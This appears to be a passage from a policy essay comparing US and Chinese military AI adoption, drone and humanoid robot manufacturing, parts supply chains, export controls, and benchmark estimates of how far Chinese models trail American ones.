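A war would therefore do most to remove the political and bureaucratic barriers, and would eventually change the culture. It would do less to supply missing parts, and soldiers would still have to learn a new way of fighting. Steckler warns that the next war may not leave time for these changes. The United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War, yet it still lost more of its B-29 bombers, which it had rushed into production, to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

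### Replicator

In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative and promised "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most of them were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

Replicator had no budget of its own. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, wanted to avoid creating "new bureaucracy", so the money came from the Army, Navy and other services. The services insisted on using their existing contracts, which were slower. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and some of the officers involved may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. One office managed the Switchblade as an aircraft while another managed it as a munition. Two officials who worked on Replicator told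 Steckler that bureaucratic hurdles like these were a key reason for the poor result, though he also blames a lack of factories.

The drones that did arrive had problems too. The Switchblade performed poorly in Ukraine, where it faced jamming that early testing had not prepared it for. The Pentagon also issued no new doctrine with the drones, so units had no guidance on how to use them. A better AI model might have helped with the jamming, but it would not have given Replicator its own budget or supplied the missing doctrine.

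The Pentagon can move faster. In summer 2025 a small company, SpektreWorks, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from an Iranian design, and it was flying in combat less than a year later. But LUCAS is a simple weapon from a specialist firm, and it is unclear whether SpektreWorks could make it in very large numbers. The Pentagon has since put groups of weapons under single managers, which might prevent some of Replicator's problems. However, a single office has managed the F-35 fighter since 2001, and the program still ran more than a decade late.

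### Helicopters and an obsolete drone

The Army's experience with helicopters and drones was more encouraging at first. In Iraq in 2006, Task Force ODIN paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. The colonel who commanded the brigade said this raised the mission success rate from 80% to as much as 95%. The task force experimented constantly, upgraded its equipment and gave each job to whichever aircraft suited it.

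In 2014 the Army began putting Apaches and a drone called the Shadow under one command, mainly to make up for a scout helicopter it was retiring. It chose the Shadow because soldiers already knew it and an Apache pilot could take control of it. But the Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Its controls also fitted poorly into the cockpit, where the crew already had too much to do. Some units deployed without their Shadows because they had better surveillance aircraft in the field.

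The Army continued anyway for more than a decade and spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Officers won promotion by persisting and reporting success, and junior leaders had few ways to pass bad news upward. Steckler's own squadron was the Army's top aviation battalion in 2021, partly because of its commitment to the pairing. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing it would end the programme.

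This is one participant's account, but it fits Horowitz's theory well. The Army had the money and had seen the idea work in combat eight years earlier, but it treated the drone as an accessory to the helicopter, much as the Royal Navy had treated the carrier as an accessory to the battleship. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre argued against buying many more drones because they would take resources from crewed aircraft.

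### Whether AI would spread faster

The Cipher Brief calls an American lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. The delay alone does not erase the lead, since if both sides take four years, the leader still gets the new capability three to six months earlier. But a long delay makes it easier for the follower to catch up. If the follower needs 10% less time than the leader's four years, it gains almost five months, which could cancel the whole lead. If adoption took four weeks, the same 10% would gain it less than three days. A short lead in models is therefore more useful if AI can make adoption quick.

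AI might spread more like newly hired staff than like machinery. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants around electric motors, but a firm that hires an accountant mostly needs to provide a computer and a login. An AI worker could use the same software, read the same manuals and take instructions in ordinary language. It could also help with adoption, for example by connecting old computer systems or sorting records. That would help the US Army. The manager of one of its AI programmes said in 2024 that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled.

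AI can also reduce the need for training. Steckler reports that drone pilots in Ukraine need about three months of training to become minimally effective. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, told ChinaTalk that 30 minutes can be enough when AI guides the final approach.

The argument is strongest for software. Since 2017, the Pentagon has been developing Maven, a system that helps find and process targets. According to an official whom Steckler cites, image recognition raised its output from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. Building the system took years, but once analysts were using it, a better model could make a large difference. A leading country that already has such systems could benefit from being even a few months ahead, although hitting more targets did not bring the United States strategic success in Iran.

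People still have to trust software before they will use it. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, one warship captain postponed an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat. Too much trust is also dangerous. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Horowitz described his research with Lauren Kahn, which found that people who know nothing about AI tend to avoid it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know more judge it better. An army that introduced AI everywhere at once could have many soldiers in the middle group.

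The comparison with new staff is weakest for doctrine, training and testing. An AI model could write a new doctrine in an afternoon, but commanders would have to accept it and units would have to practise it together. This takes time even in wartime. The United States agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine in May 2023, and the first arrived in August 2024. Ukraine then needed several more months before it could fly them consistently.

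Ukraine has shortened the testing and approval of drones and other uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. It can do so because most of them are cheap and have human operators, so soldiers stop using a model that fails. Waiting for failures in use is a poor way to test an expensive aircraft that chooses its own targets near friendly troops. The Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74% in 2025. This might speed up approvals, but two former testing directors warned that it could leave troops with weapons that fail when needed.

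### How quickly the Chinese military adopts AI

Since outsiders can't easily see which AI systems China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses, researchers study what it tries to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay based on this research at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the PLA's fast and fairly cheap experiments. The PLA wants drone swarms, systems that track ships, and hardware and software for robot dogs and humanoid robots. It works with the AI available now and expects small improvements to add up.

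The PLA also draws on China's commercial AI companies. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) describes university-affiliated researchers using DeepSeek's models to build military systems that combine intelligence from many sources and write assessments for commanders. The PLA may not need the world's best model for this kind of work.

These requests show that the PLA is ambitious and in a hurry, but, as Replicator showed, requesting a weapon does not guarantee a working one. *China's AI Arsenal* predicts that China will keep the gap with the US military narrow, but it also lists serious obstacles. The PLA has little combat experience and lacks much of the data that military AI needs, such as the signals from foreign radars. It may also be tempted to use AI to make up for its officers' inexperience, at the risk of misreading an opponent's signals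 in a crisis.

Chinese experts have raised similar concerns. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found concerns about data, sensors, secure networks and whether the AI could be trusted. The US military has some of the same problems. One that is more specific to China's political system, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025), is that intelligence officers are often afraid to contradict the official view, so AI that learns from their reports could learn the same distortions.

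Politics may also make the PLA adopt AI faster. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers and his enthusiasm for military AI both come from distrust of his commanders. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* likewise suggests that continued corruption could lead the PLA to use AI in command to bypass disloyal officers. A leader with this motive could force AI on the armed forces quickly, but officers who fear a purge are unlikely to report when it doesn't work. The US Army spent a decade on the Shadow even though its officers were under much milder pressure to report success.

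## The case that factories and parts decide

People who expect manufacturing to decide the contest argue that an army can get by with slightly older software, but if it runs short of motors or batteries, it has to wait for someone to build a factory.

When weapons are expendable, greater numbers can make up for worse software. If better software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 40% to 60%, a rival still at 40% can match the number of hits by launching 50% more drones. A rival with eight times as many drones will score more hits even if the leader's drones never miss, as long as more than one in eight of its own hit their targets. This arithmetic leaves out defence, where better software might help a side shoot down most of the attacking drones, and it assumes that both sides can bring their drones within range.

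### Losing the race to AGI and winning the industrial one

In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. They think such states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. They also discuss why an economy twice the size of its rival's could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance.

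A follower could catch up by reinvesting more of its output than the leader. Binder's doubling times are about 12 months if all output is reinvested and about 20 months if half is consumed. Suppose the leader automates a year before the follower but lets its citizens consume half its output, while the follower's government requires everything to be reinvested. If the two economies started out equal, the follower catches up 30 months after the leader began automating, and 18 months after its own start. If the follower started with twice as much industry, the leader never gets ahead.

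The example assumes that the leader doesn't cut its consumption while its rival overtakes it. Democracies have cut consumption sharply when they felt threatened, as the United States did in 1942 when it stopped making civilian cars. So an authoritarian government's advantage may mostly be that it can start making such cuts before an emergency. China's larger industrial base, which also worried Amodei, is a more dependable advantage.

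The United States leads in language models, but Beniamino Irdi, in the German Marshall Fund's *The AI Race Enters the Physical World*, thinks China has built more of the foundation for systems that act in the physical world. He expects whichever country combines the two and deploys the result at scale to gain a lasting industrial and military advantage. This is a more cautious claim than saying that factories decide the outcome, because a country would also need the models.

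Jeff Burnstein, who heads the main American robotics trade association, argues that the country that deploys the most robots may also improve its software fastest, because robots at work collect data that engineers use to train better models. Zhang (2026), in *China leading in global robotics race, but opportunities for China-US cooperation exist*, quotes him saying that China is ahead because of its national strategy, its manufacturing and its plentiful supply of parts. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but it also reports his view that the United States keeps an edge in AI and software and that the race is "still wide open".

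### How many humanoids China makes

An official of China's industry ministry said at a press conference on 19 October 2026 that Chinese companies had made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of the year and would probably make more than 100,000 by the end of the year (李, 2026, *今年我国人形机器人整机产品产量预计将突破10万台*). Market researchers give much lower numbers for world shipments in the first half. Counterpoint Research (2026) puts them at just over 22,000, Smart Analytics Global at 19,100 (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*), and IDC at nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). A Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*).

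| Who counted | What they counted | First half of 2026 | Expected for 2026 | Chinese makers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry ministry | Robots made in China | over 40,000 | over 100,000 | n/a |
| Industry alliance | Shipments by Chinese makers | over 30,000 | n/a | n/a |
| IDC | World shipments | nearly 25,000 | n/a | 95% |
| Counterpoint Research | World shipments | over 22,000 | over 50,000 | at least 86% |
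| Smart Analytics Global | World shipments | 19,100 | nearly 60,000 | over 97% |

Counterpoint's 86% is the combined share of the five largest makers, all Chinese. The two largest, Agibot and Unitree, account for about three-quarters of the world total. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives China's share as 77.9%, but that figure seems to be the proportion that customers in China bought.

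The ministry counts robots that factories have finished, while the research firms count only those that have gone to customers, so the firms' counts omit some robots. Morgan Stanley's forecast, for example, leaves out prototypes, robots on trial before an order, and those a company keeps for its own use, according to a news item from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). A company that collects training data with its own robots might keep many of them.

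Timing could account for most of the remaining gap. Counterpoint's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) and DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). That is nearly the number the ministry said Chinese factories had made by the end of June. The two counts roughly agree if robots typically reach customers about three months after leaving the factory.

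On the same pattern, shipments should pass 100,000 by the end of March 2027. Customers would have to take about 31,000 robots a quarter, nearly twice the 16,000 they took between July and September. If they don't, either unsold robots are piling up or the ministry's count includes machines that the research firms don't call humanoids. The counts were much closer in 2025. The research institute MERICS found that China made 12,870 humanoids that year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China tech war expands to humanoid robots* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reports world shipments of just over 13,000.

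Whichever count is right, countries other than China make very few humanoids. Based on the shares in the table, all non-Chinese makers together accounted for about 600 to 1,200 robots in the first half of 2026. According to Fortune, Tesla and Figure AI, two of the best-known American makers, each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025.

A ratio of 19 to 1 in humanoids is more than four doublings, so at one doubling a year the United States would need a head start of over four years to draw level. But humanoids are a tiny new industry, and the gap between the two countries' whole manufacturing sectors is much smaller. Chinese manufacturers add roughly 1.6 times as much value as American ones, which is about eight months of growth at the same rate. Which gap matters depends on how easily a car or appliance factory can switch to making robots, which depends largely on parts.

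### A humanoid and a drone, taken apart

A humanoid robot is mostly joints, typically twenty to forty. Each contains a motor, a gear that turns the motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, a sensor that measures the angle, and a small controller. A small attack drone is much simpler. Its four motors turn the propellers directly, so it needs no gears, and a cheap drone has only enough computing power to keep itself level.

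| Part | In a humanoid | In a small attack drone | Main makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | One or more per joint | Four | China; also Japan and Europe |
| Magnets | Two to four kilograms | Tens of grams | China, with about nine-tenths of world output |
| Gears and screws | In most joints | None | Japan, China, Germany, Switzerland |
| Battery | One large pack | One small pack | China; also South Korea and Japan |
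| Sensors | Cameras, force and angle sensors | One or two cameras, a motion sensor | Japan, South Korea, China, Europe |
| Main chip | A powerful processor, often from Nvidia | A cheap controller, plus a processor if autonomous | American and European designs, many made in Taiwan |

In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for a humanoid like Tesla's Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and about $131,000 without them. Bigger orders for suppliers outside China would close part of that gap, because most of them now make robot parts in small batches. There is a similar gap for finished robots. Anton van den Hengel, a machine learning professor quoted in ChinaTechNews, says a humanoid costs about $5,000 in China and that buyers struggle to find a similar American one for four or five times as much.

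The magnets are the hardest part to replace. Strong, light motors need magnets made with rare-earth metals, and in April 2025 China began to require export licences for several of these metals and the magnets that contain them. That month, Elon Musk said the rule was affecting production of Optimus. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to back a new American magnet factory, which its owner, MP Materials, expected to start up in 2028 and raise the company's capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year. A million humanoids would need 2,000 to 4,000 tonnes, so one such company could supply a large robot industry if carmakers and weapons makers left enough magnets for it. The three-year wait is a bigger obstacle, because it is several times as long as a lead of six months or a year.

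Skydio, the largest drone maker in the United States, sold some of the most autonomous drones on the market, but its software could not make up for a shortage of batteries. It bought them from a Chinese supplier, and in October 2024 China imposed sanctions on the company. Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone and expected to wait until the following spring for new sources.

Ukraine's experience is more encouraging for anyone trying to do without Chinese parts. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered a first batch of 1,000 attack drones built from components made in Ukraine. Three years of war had given its suppliers a huge, steady market of soldiers who would accept a crude product and report its faults. But a drone with no Chinese components can still depend on Chinese materials, because a factory that winds its own motors may buy the magnets from China.

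### Drones by the million

China has dominated small drones for longer than it has led in humanoids. One company, DJI, has for years sold most of the world's civilian drones. Estimates commonly put its share at around 70% or higher, both worldwide and in the United States. They usually cover drones for photography, farming and similar work, and leave out most of the attack drones that Ukrainian and Russian workshops assemble. Those workshops buy many of their motors, cameras and batteries from China, so Chinese factories supply both sides in the war.

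Ukraine's defence ministry said it bought more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025. Vladimir Putin said Russia's forces received over 1.5 million drones of various types in 2024. In November 2025 the US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, said the Army was acquiring only about 50,000 a year and wanted at least a million within two or three years. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only small attack drones, the second covers every type and the third covers a single service, but Ukraine and Russia were almost certainly building far more drones than the United States.

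The Pentagon's answer is Drone Dominance, a programme for buying cheap attack drones. It has its own budget of about $1 billion, so it avoids one of the problems that held back Replicator. Under the December 2025 plan, twelve companies would deliver 30,000 drones in the first round at about $5,000 each, and five companies would deliver 150,000 in the fourth round at about $2,300 each. Soldiers fly the companies' drones in competition before any orders are placed, so the winning drones should at least be usable.

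The whole programme would buy more than 300,000 drones over about two years, and Ukraine was already buying that many every three months in 2024. Even the final price is more than twice what most expendable drones cost in Ukraine. The comparison isn't exact, because American drones must meet other requirements, including rules against certain Chinese parts. But repeated orders give suppliers a reason to build factories, which a single large purchase would not. The programme may matter more for those factories than for the drones.

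### Both governments restrict the trade

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them, stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) gives two reasons: foreign robots could collect data or let an outsider take control of them, and relying on them leaves American supply chains open to disruption. The rule applies to every foreign country unless the Pentagon grants an exemption. An FCC fact sheet (2026) says the rule covers humanoids and four-legged robots but doesn't affect federal government purchases or models the FCC has already approved, which companies can still import and sell.

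The origin of the parts matters too. According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026), "foreign-produced" means anything that fails the government's Buy American test, which includes domestic content requirements. If an American company assembles robots in Texas from mostly Chinese parts, its next model could count as foreign under the rule.

The FCC had already taken a similar step against drones on 22 December 2025, when it listed nearly all foreign-made drones and critical drone parts, according to the law firm Wiley Rein. It has since made exceptions for toys, for drones and parts on a Pentagon-approved list, and for those that pass the Buy American test. The last two exceptions expire on 1 January 2028, so American drone makers have a little over a year to prepare.

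*US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026) quotes a Morningstar analyst who expects the robot rule to protect American developers from cheap competition without materially slowing China. Sales figures support the prediction about China, since customers there bought 78% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 by IDC's count, and more than 85% by Smart Analytics Global's. Protection also has a downside for the United States, because American firms that pay more for robots will probably use fewer of them and collect less data.

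China announced its own controls on 30 November 2026, and they take effect on 29 December. The official text from the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), requires an export licence for legged robots that meet any one of several conditions. For robots that walk on feet, these include:

- a weight of at least 80 kg with the battery;
- a top speed of at least 20 km/h;
- a range of at least 15 km;
- the ability to work at 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below;
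- radio or satellite communication.

Robots with wheels on their legs have higher limits for speed and range. The controls also cover powerful joints designed for the restricted robots. Two-legged robots are exempt unless they can be joined into a restricted machine, so Chinese companies can keep exporting most humanoids without a licence.

The software rules are much broader. They cover all legged robots, including humanoids, as Radar Digital's *China restricts exports of robots and robotics software* (2026) also notes. Exporters will need licences for specially designed operating systems, simulators, and systems for collecting data and training models. The technology list includes robotic hands, motion control and the coordination of robots in swarms, but exempts motion-control technology used in basic research. Foreign customers can therefore buy a finished humanoid far more easily than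 the software and technology to develop a better one.

A ministry spokesperson said the restricted items could be used for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and promised to approve applications that meet the requirements, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The effect of the controls will depend largely on how many licences the ministry grants. They do suggest that Beijing considers its robot software worth protecting, which is hard to square with the common view that China makes the hardware and America makes the software.

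### Stage shows, allies and chips

Most of the humanoids in the shipment figures do little industrial work. In Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment, performances, research and data collection. Another 19% greeted or guided people or served in shops, 13% went to factories and 5% went to warehouses. About 4,000 robots were therefore in factories and warehouses worldwide, some of them in trials. Factories install over half a million conventional industrial robots a year, so humanoids still add little to industrial power. But China also installs more than half of the conventional robots.

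The share of humanoids doing practical work is growing. According to Koetsier, labs, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres took 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% a year earlier. But parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, which means that much of the change is still from one kind of public display to another. MERICS thinks humanoids are still far from full autonomy. The Chinese arms maker Norinco has shown one that appears to crawl under barbed wire and drop a mock explosive charge, but according to ChinaTechNews, the footage came with no information on whether the robot could act on its own.

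If these robots are held back by their control software, a lead in models could matter more than a lead in robots. Humanoids that can only dance are of little use in industry, even to an owner with 100,000 of them. But if their hands, sensors and processors are good enough, a software update could put them to work almost at once, as it did for the follower's half a million drones in the earlier example. How much China gains from building early therefore depends on whether the robots it builds now have the hardware to use later software. Many probably don't, since a robot built for the stage doesn't need hands that can assemble a pump.

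Factories can also multiply quickly. The best evidence comes from China, whose humanoid makers went from 12,870 robots in all of 2025 to more than 40,000 in six months of 2026, about six times the 2025 rate. Unitree, now one of the two largest, began in 2016 with about $300,000 from an early investor. The United States has enough money to attempt something similar. Smart Analytics Global expects the world's humanoid makers to take in about $1.6 billion in 2026, while American private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in 2025, according to the figures Irdi cites. But Unitree grew up among suppliers that already made motors and batteries for electric cars, drones and household electronics, and an American start-up can't get a similar network of nearby suppliers just by raising money.

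Allies could supply much of what the United States lacks. Japan makes some of the best precision gears, South Korea makes batteries, and Germany and Switzerland make the screws that move a robot's legs. Together these countries can probably build a humanoid without Chinese parts, though at a higher price and in smaller numbers. One obstacle is the FCC's rule, which treats a new robot from Japan or South Korea as foreign until the Pentagon approves it.

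MERICS found that China's robot makers rely heavily on Nvidia's technology to develop their robots' intelligence and warned that this could slow them down. The United States leads in chip design and restricts exports of the best chips to China, so it can respond to a shortage of magnets by limiting China's supply of processors. Either side can use substitutes, but a weaker chip may make a robot slower to react, and a motor without rare-earth magnets is usually heavier for the same strength.

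Over ten years, control of chips is probably a stronger position than control of magnets, since a magnet factory takes about three years to build and China has spent well over a decade trying to match the most advanced chips. Over one or two years, neither side would have time to replace what the other withholds. Both would have to fight or compete mostly with the machines, spare parts and production lines they already had, and China has many more of these for small drones and humanoids.

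## How long a lead in models lasts

People who think factories will decide the contest assume that a follower will get comparable software before the leader can build a supply chain. Most of the recent measurements put the follower three to eight months behind. The best closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, are American, while the best open-weight models are Chinese. Analysts therefore often use the gap between closed and open models as a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China.

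### How a score becomes a number of months

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from school exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and finds the values that best fit the results, assuming that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where p is the chance that the model completes the task. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then looks for an older American model with the same ability as the Chinese one and counts the months between their releases. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

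On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

On the tests DeepSeek chose, the gap was only two months. Some of the difference comes from easy tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, both too near the maximum to show much difference between them. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. Published questions can also end up in a model's training data. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

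A percentage gap is even harder to interpret. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the lowest on record. On the mathematics problems above, two models eight months apart also differ by 3%.

The length of the task matters too. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. On short tasks, the model did as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute gives the second result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

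### Three months or eight

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the lowest recent estimate, based on how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists longer gaps for particular skills. One of these skills is reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs, which is closer to a robot's work than most tests are.

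| Who measured | When (2026) | What the tests covered | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May | Many fields, average since January | 4 |
| CAISI | July | Several fields, GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| UK AISI | July | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | September | Furniture assembly | 7 |
| Epoch AI | October | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
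| Raschka | December | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

The two May figures are based on a similar gap in ability and differ mainly in how each group converted that gap into time. Epoch AI's four months correspond to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI's tests put DeepSeek's model at the level of GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 was among the best available.

It is unclear whether the lead is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI put the average lead at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In cybersecurity, UK AISI found that the lead had shrunk from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, did not estimate the lead in months but found a large difference on the hardest tasks. The leading American models gained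 full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into an attack, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

All these figures also describe only the past. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when Moonshot launched the model on 23 October, it scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Six weeks later it was 11 or 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The 93 days measure how long Moonshot took to reach an old score, and nobody yet knows how long it will take to reach the new ones.

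Even so, every figure in the table is well under a year, whereas Aschenbrenner assumes a lead of one to three years in his comparison with Iraq, and Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 assumes 12 to 24 months. If industrial output doubled every year, a lead of three to eight months would give the leader about 20% to 60% more output than an otherwise equal rival. If AI made research ten times as fast, the same lead would equal two and a half to seven years of ordinary progress. That much progress could matter a great deal in a war, but it is well short of the 20 to 30 years Aschenbrenner has in mind.

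### Papers, downloads, staff and theft

The follower does not have to rediscover everything the leader knows, because researchers publish many of their methods and any laboratory with the necessary chips can use them. The leader benefits too, since DeepSeek and other Chinese companies describe their work in technical reports that Americans can read.

A country that could never train a frontier model can download an open-weight one, such as Kimi, and be only a few months behind the United States. This makes it hard for any country to keep a long lead over the rest of the world, even if it could hold one over China. Smaller models also catch up quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor matched the best models from a year or less before. This matters for robots and drones because they can't carry the chips that the largest models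 need.

Staff who change jobs take their knowledge with them, including what they learned from failed experiments, which companies rarely publish. In 2025 the Chinese company Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, and made him its chief AI scientist. But expertise doesn't replace computing power. In November 2026 Tencent said its next model would be late, and EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) quotes an analyst who blames American chip controls for delays in China.

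Theft could close the gap in a day, because anyone who copies a model's parameters has the model. The thief would still need chips to run it and wouldn't learn from the parameters how to train its successor, so the gap would open again unless the thief kept stealing. Stolen designs and methods are useful for longer. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. Better security at the laboratories would slow such theft, but it can do little to stop knowledge from spreading through published papers and departing employees.

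### What distillation is worth

Distillation works because good answers are easier to copy than to produce. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The technique is common, and companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

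In September 2026 Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Chinese laboratories depend on distillation, but DeepSeek's researchers have made a rough estimate. In internal discussions in October, they put their lag behind the best American models at three to six months and thought it could grow to nine months if they could no longer distil. By that estimate, distillation saves them three to six months, or between a third and two-thirds of the nine-month lag. That would make it a major reason, perhaps the largest, why Chinese models are so close behind. But the lag would still be under a year without distillation, so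 Chinese developers must be doing a good deal of the work themselves. The estimate reached the public second-hand, and the researchers could be wrong about their own dependence.

American companies are now trying to stop distillation. Parekh's *AI* (2026), drawing on a report by The Information, describes safeguards that put a statistical fingerprint in a model's text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Z.AI missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of such safeguards, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, a model a quarter of the size, which it says performs as well as much larger ones.

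Distillation also copies some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. One plausible reason is that the public versions of American models block many dangerous requests, so a copier gets few good examples to learn from. If so, a lead might last longer in AI's most military uses than in programming or mathematics.

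### Smuggled chips and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Some Chinese companies still bought smuggled chips, and many rented computing power in data centres abroad, which the rules did not clearly forbid. The Singapore company Megaspeed served Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, and the US Justice Department is investigating whether it also diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

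Washington began cracking down on chip smuggling about a year ago, and in November 2026 it moved to restrict chip rental too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued a rule meant to stop remote access through third countries from undermining the existing limits (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips supply. Linked data centres count as one, so a company can't avoid the limit by spreading its work across them. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

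Moonshot got most of its Nvidia computing power from abroad and used it to train Kimi K3. It has cancelled a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas. Since Moonshot makes the best open-weight model, the slower releases alone could add several months to the measured gap.

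China's own chips can't make up the shortfall soon. Parekh reports that the chips Nvidia makes this year will provide more than 25 times as much AI computing power as Huawei's. The effect could reverse over a longer period. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) think the restrictions will hurt in the short term but give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip industry. The short-term effect is the relevant one for a two-year contest.

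### Methods, secrecy and unreleased models

Chip controls would do less to hold China back if good methods could make up for a shortage of chips. The Business Times says a key advantage of Chinese companies is that they can develop competitive models at much lower cost. Their models are often cheaper to run, too. UK AISI estimated that, on tasks both models always solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures are based on advertised prices, which may not reflect how much computing power each model uses.

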